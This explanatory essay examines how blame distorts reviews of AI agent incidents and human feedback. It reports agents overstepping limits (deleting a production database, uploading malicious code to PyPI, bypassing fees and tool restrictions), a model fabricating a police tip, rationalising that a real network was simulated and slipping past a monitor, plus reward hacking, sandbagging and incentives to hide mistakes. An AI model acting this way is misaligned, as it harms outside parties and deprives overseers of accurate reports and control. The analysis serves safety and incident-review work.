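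Anthropic learned how misleading a model's account can be when it investigated incidents that occurred during tests of Claude. In each test, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated, and in July 2026 Anthropic said publicly that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation.

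In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its investigators had paused copies of the run at various points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers it was told were private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

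The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the code, it wrote that its target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%. It took actions outside the test area about 45% of the time with or without those signs, so its stated belief seems to have had little influence on its behavior, at least while there was some doubt. When one line stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

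Crane asked the question after the deletion, so the answer is probably even weaker evidence than answers from a model interrupted partway through its task. Reasoning written before an action is more useful, but Ezell and colleagues and Anthropic both caution that it may not reflect everything that led to the action. Models' accounts do have some value, though. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. If an agent confesses that it never checked which environment a volume belonged to, a reviewer can look for that check in the log.

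A confession can also affect a review, because colleagues may feel they have their answer once a person admits fault. A fluent apology from an agent might have the same effect, but reviewers would still need to investigate the token and the backups.

### Where the inquiry stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so reviewers have to stop tracing them at some point. Those looking for a culprit are likely to stop when they find one. Published accounts of the PocketOS deletion emphasize different causes.

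Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to giving the agent access to production code. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also emphasizes that PocketOS let the agent work with live infrastructure, but reports Crane's view that the "systemic failures" went beyond a single bad command.

| Emphasis of the explanation | Where it appears | Remedy it suggests | What it leaves unexplained |
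|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's "autonomous decision" | OECD entry, in text generated by AI | Retrain or replace the model | Why one command could destroy both the data and the backups |
| The decision to give the agent access | Freedom of the Press Foundation and TechSpot | Keep agents away from live systems | Why the agent deleted anything to fix a login problem |
| A powerful token and security flaws at Railway, the cloud host | Hackread | Limit tokens and protect backups | Why the agent used the token, and why it was within reach |

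These accounts also differ on how the agent got access to PocketOS's live database. If the company knowingly gave it access, the company took an obvious risk. But The Verge reports that the agent found the token and that the team hadn't realized the token would allow this kind of access. In that case, PocketOS may have been careless about where it kept the token, but it did not knowingly let the agent delete its data. Readers would judge Crane and his team quite differently depending on which account they read, even though narrower permissions would have prevented the loss in both cases.

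Ezell and colleagues' framework helps investigators keep several explanations open. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are contextual factors, and PocketOS and Railway should have records of both. Possible system factors include scaffolding that allowed the deletion without confirmation and training that favored finishing the task over asking for help. To test these, investigators would need Cursor's logs and system prompt, and information from Anthropic about training. The agent may also have misunderstood what the volume contained, or failed to consider stopping. Its written reasoning could help distinguish these errors.

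The public evidence about the token is fairly good, but the evidence about almost everything else is poor. Reruns like those suggested for the booking case would help. If several models deleted the volume when given the same token, there would be little reason to single out Claude Opus 4.6. If only one model did, its developer would have more to explain, but PocketOS would still need a safer token.

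An inquiry can also stop early without blaming anyone. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that Anthropic attributed the internet connection in its cybersecurity tests to a misunderstanding with a testing partner and called the incidents closer to operational failures. This was a reasonable first explanation, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the misunderstanding does not explain why Claude Mythos 5 ignored signs that it was on the real internet.

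The September investigation found that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing. When investigators showed the same model each piece of output separately, it judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and faulted the model for recklessly pursuing its task. The investigators looked for a root cause in the model's training but found no definitive one.

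Anthropic attributed the limits of its first analysis to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The first explanation was also more flattering to its product, but that alone doesn't show that the company chose it for that reason. It has since given the evaluation organization METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. Some news coverage settled on an explanation close to the one Anthropic had just withdrawn. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, describing the September findings, concluded that the environment had accidentally given the model false information and the model had believed it.

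### From an explanation to a remedy

Reviewers who blame an engineer may recommend dismissal or more training, and those who blame a model may recommend replacing it. Replacing the model can help a good deal but still leave a considerable risk. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

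Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the original incidents, but the model's uncorrected reasoning could still cause harm elsewhere. Anthropic changed both its environments and its training, and added monitoring. But when investigators tried one of the new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and missed the incident.

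In October, Anthropic published a second review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behavior. It describes cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used shortened web addresses to get around limits on its own tools. Anthropic concluded that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact." It did not name the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details as a result. Outsiders therefore have less to check than they do with the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic released.

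More details of one case became public because the Philadelphia police discussed it. An automated test had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. The tip, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), said the writer had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the site contained no description.

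According to Anthropic, the test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." Reviewers who concentrate on the lie could easily miss this contextual factor. The test sent a model to random live pages and told it to do things there. Even so, a witness statement about a murder is an obviously bad choice of example task, and better training might have led the model to skip the page.

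Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its review to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits the cases involving tokens and fees, and may also fit the PocketOS agent's response to a login problem. It fits the false tip less well, because nothing in the published account suggests that a restriction blocked the model from completing its task. If reviewers treated the tip as persistence, they might train the model to stop at obstacles without making it less likely to invent a witness.

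Anthropic's remedies were broader than that label suggests. It shut down the testing process responsible for the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began modifying the model's training. These remedies addressed both the model and the conditions in which it worked, whereas the public discussion of PocketOS focused on the agent and its confession.

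### Late disclosure and the reporting rules

Anthropic pointed to the incident's small impact. The police agreed that their own safeguards had limited the impact, since the website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. But they said this made it no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident "unacceptable."

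The police have a good argument, because Claude's action and Anthropic's precautions would have been the same if the spam filter had failed and a detective had spent a week on the tip. "Minimal real-world impact" accurately describes the outcome but is little help in judging the action or the precautions. Outcome bias can lead reviewers to judge a failure too leniently when luck limits the harm, as well as too harshly when luck makes it worse.

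The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The company took 72 days to discover the incident and nine more to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, while the second depended on how quickly Anthropic investigated and decided whom to tell. Calling the whole period "late disclosure" could suggest that the company knew about the tip all along.

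Current reporting rules mainly address the second period. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring.

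The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for a first incident report from companies that sign it: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. Companies must also describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. Ezell and colleagues, writing about a draft that already included these requirements, pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

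California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
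- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not analyze the cause. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the White House has also ordered AI companies to report security incidents.

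The false tip did no serious harm, so it would not qualify under California's law and probably would not under the EU's definition. The PocketOS deletion also falls outside California's categories, and its status under European rules could depend on whether temporarily losing business data counts as serious harm to property. Most of these thresholds depend on what happened after the agent acted, so a spam filter or a recovered backup can determine whether regulators hear about an incident. The deadlines in California and the EU code start only when the company learns of an incident, so the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted toward either.

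## How blame distorts human feedback on agent mistakes

The booking agent's developer may never see the firm's incident review, but it may use people's ratings of the agent's work to train the next version. An angry rater could then affect how the agent behaves at thousands of other firms.

### From a rating to a change in the agent

Suppose the booking agent reports at the end of its work that it deleted the volume and has now found that the volume held live bookings. A rater gives the record one point out of five. If records containing an admission usually score badly, the reward model (the second model, which predicts people's ratings) may give lower scores to admissions in general, including in records that no person reads.

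The training method must then spread the predicted score over the agent's steps. Some methods apply the same score to every step. Others use eligibility traces, which give recent steps more of the credit or blame. In an invented example, the rater's penalty is 8 points and each step counts half as much as the one after it. The admission was the most useful thing the agent did, but it receives the full 8-point penalty, while the deletion receives 4, the false label 2 and the use of the key 1.

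Over many runs, some of these errors cancel out. If the agent opens a settings file in good runs as well as bad ones, training won't discourage opening it for long. Errors that penalize admissions don't cancel out this way, because an agent has nothing to admit when a run goes well.

| Stage | How blame could enter | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A person rates the run | Anger, apparent intent or the size of the loss lowers the score | How people reward and punish simple virtual learners, and which AI errors annotators catch |
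| A model estimates reward from the ratings | The model penalizes whatever tends to accompany blame, such as an admission | What happens when a learner treats people's signals as plain reward |
| Training spreads the reward over steps or agents | The penalty falls on the wrong step or the wrong agent | What people change after losing a game with two AI advisers |

The experiments in the last column did not measure blame, and most used learners far simpler than today's agents. They can show where human feedback goes wrong, but not how much blame adds to the problem.

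### Rewards as messages

People often use rewards to tell a learner something, but a learning algorithm usually treats a reward as a quantity to maximize. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what it was about. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf before Sophie had done anything with it, apparently to encourage her to pick it up. Her algorithm could only treat the reward as feedback on the current situation.

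In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the learner so that people could also guide its next action, and it learned better on several measures. *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's summary of this research, suggests that a learner should also show people what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object first.

About 70% of the rewards Sophie's teachers gave were positive, so they were not especially punitive. Most gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought she would learn better from praise. Teachers may also have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. However, nobody lost anything when she put the eggs in the oven, so the experiment is weak evidence of how raters behave when they have just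 read about a real loss.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, examined what happens when a learner simply maximizes the rewards people give it. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. If a teacher gives the dog one point for each step toward the house and takes away half a point for each step back, the dog gains half a point every time it retreats and returns. A dog that understands the teacher will go inside, but one that only maximizes points can earn more by walking back and forth.

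In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that a dog could exploit by going in circles. This result did not depend on the researchers' assumptions about how much praise makes up for a scolding, because participants had said which combinations they thought a dog would like.

In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people taught learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximized reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. Participants taught the second kind the whole task. They taught the reward-maximizers to stay on the path, but often could not get them to go into the house. They also did not reduce the rewards that these learners were exploiting, although they had been told that their pay depended on the result. Simulated teachers who concentrated their rewards on reaching the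 house succeeded with every kind of learner, so the task was possible to teach.

People also treat punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones. A rater might therefore give the booking run the lowest score to convey that deleting a firm's records is serious. A human contractor would probably understand which act the rater meant. An agent trained to maximize its score could learn to avoid deleting records, but it could also learn to leave the deletion out of its final message.

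Raters of language models often judge a whole record instead of each step, so an agent can't collect points by walking in circles exactly as the dog did. But if raters are so impressed by a quick apology and repair that they score the run above one with no mistake, the agent can still earn more by breaking something and fixing it.

### The same step, praised and punished

Feedback also depends on what a rater has come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told participants that their virtual dog was already "bad," "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. A bad dog walked straight across the squares, an alright dog took a long way around, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the long way around.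 Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

The first step of that round was the same for everyone, but people who had been training a bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good one gave it −10.8. The first group saw an improvement, while the others saw a dog that had failed to improve or had become worse. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

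MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings resemble what researchers call an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation and *a* the action. Q is the value of taking that action and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behavior from that point. Suppose a partial check before a deletion is worth −4. Its advantage is +6 for a reckless agent whose usual behavior is worth −10, but −4 for a careful agent whose usual behavior is worth 0. So a teacher can sensibly praise the first agent and criticize the second for the same action.

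The COACH algorithm treats feedback as dependent on the learner's policy, meaning its current way of acting. An earlier method, TAMER, treats each rating as an estimate of how good the action is, regardless of who took it. When people gradually stop praising something the learner has mastered, a TAMER learner can treat the silence as a lower value and unlearn the behavior. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls the two approaches policy-dependent and policy-independent.

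Raters who expect a lot from an agent with a good record may punish its rare mistakes more severely than the frequent mistakes of an agent with a poor record. This may be a good way to teach an agent, but it distorts the comparison if the developer uses the scores to decide which agent is safer. It also causes trouble if the developer pools ratings of several versions of an agent, because the reward model is then trained on both praise and criticism for the same step.

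### Correcting the wrong adviser

When several agents work together and the result comes late, people have to work out which one to correct. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. They analyzed 26 players, each of whom commanded five aircraft over six games. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players saw their final score when each game ended.

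The timing of the defense mattered most. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defense adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after a bad game, players often delayed their attack and kept the same defensive strategy. They were more likely to stay with an early attack after a good game.

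Parakh and Feigh interpret this as biased error attribution, in which players corrected the attack when the defense had caused more of the trouble. A development team could make the same mistake with coding agents. If one agent writes a faulty plan and another carries it out, raters who see only the broken website might mark down the agent that ran the last command. Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to share responsibility for good outcomes and to assign it to one party after bad ones.

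The game provides only indirect evidence of blame, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from changes in strategy. Players who delayed the attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve for the defense, an explanation the researchers consider plausible. That would be a sensible response to losing a carrier, since both tasks drew on the same five aircraft. The difficulty also changed from game to game in a fixed order, so players may partly have been adapting to a new opponent.

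### When a bad outcome should lower the score

Raters can give a run a low score because it ended badly without showing outcome bias. If a developer wants its agent to cause less harm, the rating should reflect harm, and raters who ignored the stranded guests would fail to measure it. Outcomes can also reveal dangers that raters wouldn't recognize in the record. For example, one method of cleaning up files might look reasonable but destroy data more often than another.

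Suppose a careful method loses data in 1% of runs and a reckless one in 10%, and raters subtract 100 points for every loss. Some careful runs will receive an undeserved penalty, and most reckless runs will receive none. But over many runs the careful method averages −1 point and the reckless one −10, so training will favor the careful method even if raters judge only the outcome.

This defense depends on having enough runs and sampling them fairly. In 20 runs of each method, the reckless method has a 12% chance of losing no data, and the careful one has an 18% chance of losing data at least once. If raters see only runs that led to customer complaints about lost data, every run contains a loss, both methods average −100, and the ratings give no reason to prefer the careful one.

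Fair sampling can't correct for everything that affects a rater. Anger carried over from earlier wrongs barely distorts comparisons between runs if it lowers every score equally, but it distorts them more if it lowers scores only for runs that resemble a notorious failure, because raters then penalize the resemblance as well as the damage.

The sample is also unfair if an agent can affect which losses raters discover. Suppose two agents lose data equally often, but one reports every loss, while raters discover only one in five of the other's losses. Subtracting 100 points for each known loss would make the second agent look five times safer.

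### Which mistakes raters notice

People catch some kinds of AI mistakes more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Raters of a coding agent might likewise spot a crashed program much more easily than an access key with excessive permissions.

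Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong. Apparently to save effort, they flagged fewer answers, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to make corrections, and a fuller analysis found no reliable difference. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference either.

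People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so skeptics may share some other trait that makes them good at checking. Still, a rater who is hard on AI isn't necessarily a worse judge of its work.

One result suggests that raters don't hold an AI's early mistakes against it. The first three answers were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the next seven. A wrong emissions figure hurt nobody, though, so participants had little reason to become angry.

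People may also respond to how an AI explains a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between apologies from a chatbot. A rote apology said little more than "I'm sorry," an empathic one acknowledged the user's feelings, and an explanatory one described how the mistake happened. Participants generally preferred the explanatory apologies, but they preferred empathic ones when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption about a user's career. They had no clear preference when it had invented a source.

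A chatbot trained on these choices would learn to give the explanation people like best, whether or not it is true. One explanatory apology attributed the sexist assumption to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data. This is plausible, but participants had no way to check it.

The experiment cannot show whether people reward an AI for disclosing a mistake that nobody has noticed. In every story, the user had already caught the error, and the chatbot apologized and successfully corrected it whichever option participants chose. To test disclosure, researchers would have to compare ratings of an agent that reports its own mistake with ratings of one that says nothing, and include raters who don't discover the mistake.

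### When hiding a mistake pays

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how raters could unintentionally teach an agent to hide mistakes. Suppose an agent loses 5 points when it discloses a mistake. If it hides the mistake, raters catch it 20% of the time and otherwise deduct nothing.

If raters also subtract 5 points when they catch a hidden mistake, an agent loses an average of only 1 point per mistake it hides. With a 20-point penalty, the average loss is still only 4 points. The agent scores higher on average by hiding mistakes than by admitting them unless raters subtract more than 25 points when they catch one it hid.

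In general, if *d* is the penalty for a disclosed mistake, *c* the total penalty for a caught concealment and *p* the chance of catching it, disclosure is the better choice when *pc* > *d*, or:

c > d / p

| Chance of catching a hidden mistake | With a 5-point penalty for disclosure, concealment must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 6.25 points |

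Blame matters here mainly because it can change the ratio between the penalties for disclosed and concealed mistakes. Suppose raters start by subtracting 5 points for a disclosed mistake and 30 for a concealed one, which is enough to make disclosure the better option for the agent. If anger doubles both penalties, disclosure is still better. But if a frank admission makes the deletion seem deliberate and raters double only the penalty for disclosed mistakes, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 50 points to keep disclosure the better option. At 30 points, the agent would do better to hide the mistake.

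Rating scales may also be too short to deter agents from hiding mistakes. On a scale from one to five, raters can take away at most four points. If hidden mistakes are detected 20% of the time, even the harshest possible rating lowers the average score for hiding by only 0.8 points. Taking off even one point for a disclosed mistake would then give agents a higher average score for hiding mistakes than for disclosing them.

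Removing the penalty for disclosed mistakes would solve this problem but could make the agent careless. Suppose that checking a volume lowers the agent's score by 1 point because it takes longer, and reduces the chance of a mistake from 30% to 5%. If the agent discloses its mistakes, checking avoids a penalty 25% of the time on average, so the penalty must be more than 4 points to make checking worthwhile. A penalty of 5 is high enough to encourage care, but raters must then catch concealment often enough or punish it severely enough to make disclosure the better choice.

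Very severe penalties for concealment can also lead an agent to confess to mistakes it probably didn't make. If an agent is unsure whether it made a mistake, there might be a 10% chance that it did and a 20% chance that raters would catch the mistake if so. With a 300-point penalty for concealment, staying silent would lose it 6 points on average, so it would do better to confess and take the 5-point penalty. Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. If the agent hides five mistakes during training, there is about a one-in-three chance that raters catch none of them.

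If runs in which the agent hides mistakes receive higher scores on average, training will tend to make hiding more common, even if the agent does none of these calculations.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

OpenAI has tested a way to reward a model for admitting bad work without removing the penalty for the work itself. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward it got by cheating.

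In the illustrative model, admitting a mistake in a confession carries no penalty, so even a small reward for honesty makes admitting it the better choice. The scoring of the main answer can still penalize any bad work it detects.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating on tests or breaking instructions. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking its instructions and not confessing. The share of violations it failed to confess would be higher than 4.4%, unless it broke its instructions every time. If it broke them in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of its violations.

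Another experiment used a deliberately weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. In one task, the sentences in a letter had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the model's main answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly all its violations.

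In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by arguing that an honest confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession that follows might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if the model can point to the line of code that fools the tests, the judge can probably verify the confession more than half the time, so confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

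This explanation also implies that confessions will fail when a model hasn't recognized its mistake. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion or ambiguous instructions. The booking agent's notes labeled the live volume as test data, so its confession might have listed the borrowed key but not the loss of the bookings.

In a later comparison using improved training, the model was generally more likely after training to say that its bad behavior had broken an instruction. A test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, seemed to show the opposite. The model had a reason to sandbag because the developer had said it would not release a model that scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. A reviewer reading such a confession would learn what happened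 but not the motive, which matters a great deal for blame.

Barak and colleagues also compared giving a monitor the model's confessions with giving it the model's written reasoning. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though they helped in some tests. The researchers suggest using both, because a confession follows a fixed format and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the confession method as an early proof of concept, tested with relatively little training.

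These experiments used AI judges, so they didn't test whether human raters can keep the two rewards separate. If a rater reads the booking agent's confession before scoring its work, the confession could lower that score, and the agent would again be penalized for confessing. The rater might not notice this effect, since the confession would also draw attention to real faults that the rater had missed.

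## Which changes to reviews reduce the distortion

Anger about another company's failure can make an engineer look reckless to a reviewer, who may not notice its influence. Telling reviewers to be fair is therefore unlikely to be enough. Fischhoff's students still showed hindsight bias when he asked them to ignore the outcome. More promising remedies change what reviewers see and what they have to write down, or protect the people who tell them the truth.

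### Making reviewers explain their reasoning

The best direct evidence for any remedy concerns anger left over from an unrelated event. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants either a video that made them angry or an emotionally neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, participants then judged responsibility and punishment in four fictional cases of harm, including one about a badly parked car and one about an unsafe machine. Some participants were accountable for their judgments, while others were anonymous.

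In one experiment, anger led participants to use fewer of the facts in each case and carried over into harsher blame and punishment. Participants who were held accountable for their judgments used more of the facts, and their anger influenced those judgments less. The results held across all four cases, which varied in the harm done and the defendants' intentions. However, the defendants were all human, and the experiment did not involve professional reviewers or real incidents.

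*Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) links anger to a feeling of certainty about what happened and who caused it, which may explain why angry people look at fewer facts. Requiring reviewers to explain a conclusion could expose how little evidence supports it. Paying them to be accurate may work less well, because leftover emotions can affect decisions even when real money is at stake.

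Accountability can also backfire. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, review research in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously, but also research in which it made them defensive, more committed to failing projects and more easily distracted by weak evidence. It may encourage conformity too. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predict that people who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed to a position, will take the easy option and say something the audience will accept.

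If the booking firm's chief executive has already called the deletion a user error, making the reviewer answer to the chief executive could make the review worse. The reviewer should instead expect questions from someone whose opinion they do not know. They should learn this before opening the logs, because by the time the report is finished they will have a conclusion to defend.

### Punishment disguised as prevention

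Reviewers may also recommend something that hurts the engineer and give a respectable reason for it. Fincher and Tetlock (2015), in *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity*, found this kind of disguised punishment in a study of a much more extreme offense. Participants chose a prison for a man who had raped and tortured a child. When the two prisons differed only in violence, 82% chose the less violent one. When they also differed in cost, security and other ways, about two-thirds chose the more violent one, regardless of which prison was described as more violent. Only 5% of those who chose it gave violence as their main reason.

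In another experiment, with about 200 students, the researchers put parts of paintings at the top of the survey. When the paintings showed no eyes, 69% of students chose the violent prison, compared with 42% when eyes looked out from the page. Pictures of eyes have had inconsistent effects in other research, so a firm has little reason to expect much from posters of eyes. This remedy also differs from the one that Lerner and colleagues tested, because the students did not have to justify their choices to anyone.

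The prison experiment is more useful as a warning about recommendations that could serve several purposes. "Remove the engineer's access to live systems" could be a sensible precaution or a penalty. A reviewer should have to write down which failure the recommendation would prevent and how. If the agent found the key in a project file, removing the engineer's own access would not have stopped it.

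### Judging the decision before learning the outcome

Outcome bias and hindsight bias need a different remedy, because even a calm, accountable reviewer can be unable to forget the lost bookings. The firm could give someone who doesn't know the outcome the log up to the moment before the deletion, and ask whether the agent or engineer should have done anything differently. Anyone who receives a single log will guess that it ended badly, so the firm should mix it with logs from ordinary runs.

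An outside engineer might read ten shortened logs and object to a borrowed key in four of them, including three from runs where nothing went wrong. The firm would then learn that borrowing keys is a common problem and that its own engineer was no more careless than the others. If the outsider objected only to the failed run, the firm would have better evidence that someone missed a warning.

The experiments with anesthesiologists and students show that knowing the outcome biases judgments of a decision, but they do not test whether hiding the outcome from an outside reviewer removes that bias from incident reviews. Hiding the outcome would be hard after a famous failure, because the outsider might recognize the case. Reviewers also need to know the outcome eventually, so they should record their judgment of the decision first, then explain any change they make after learning what happened.

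Tetlock and Mellers warn that judging only the process can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. An approval prompt would pass such a review even if engineers click through it eighty times a day. But rewarding people only for outcomes invites manipulation. They describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services. A team that loses its bonus after every data loss might start calling losses "sync errors." The booking firm could avoid both problems by hiding the outcome when it judges a single decision and counting outcomes over many runs when it judges a method.

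### Comparing the agent with a person and rating each party

To check for prejudice about machines, a firm could write a second version of the incident summary that replaces "the agent" with "a contractor", then compare how reviewers judge the same act in each. Different people should review each version, because Scheutz and Malle found that judging a robot first changed how people judged a human. Having one reviewer read both might create a difference or hide one.

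The two reviewers can disagree for good reasons, such as what a contractor would be expected to know, and the comparison is useful because they have to state those reasons. It is untested as a remedy, and the evidence suggests that collecting facts may do more. In Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, facts about the crash were enough to remove the small difference in blame between a taxi driver and a self-driving car.

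Reviewers should first rate the fault of the user, deployer, developer and agent separately, with a reason for each rating. This avoids the forced trade-offs of dividing 100 points among them, where raising one party's share lowers another's. Reviewers need to divide the fault only if someone has to split the costs. If they then remove the agent from the division, they should record who receives its share and why.

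Researchers have compared these formats but have not tested the sequence. Changing the form will not remove every pattern, since McManus and colleagues found the same shift of blame toward companies with both formats.

### What blameless reviews protect

Many software companies try to keep blame out of incident reviews. Atlassian's *How to run a blameless postmortem* tells reviewers to assume that everyone acted with the best intentions given what they knew. The aim is to remove the fear of humiliation or dismissal so people describe their mistakes accurately. A blameless review can still identify who made the mistake.

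Atlassian, which sells software for managing incidents, describes how one of its own engineers took down the entire company for 45 minutes with an error in a configuration file. Atlassian kept the engineer and added an automatic check that the file would work before loading it. Later it stopped people from editing the configuration by hand. This is a good remedy, but the company might also have found it in an ordinary review.

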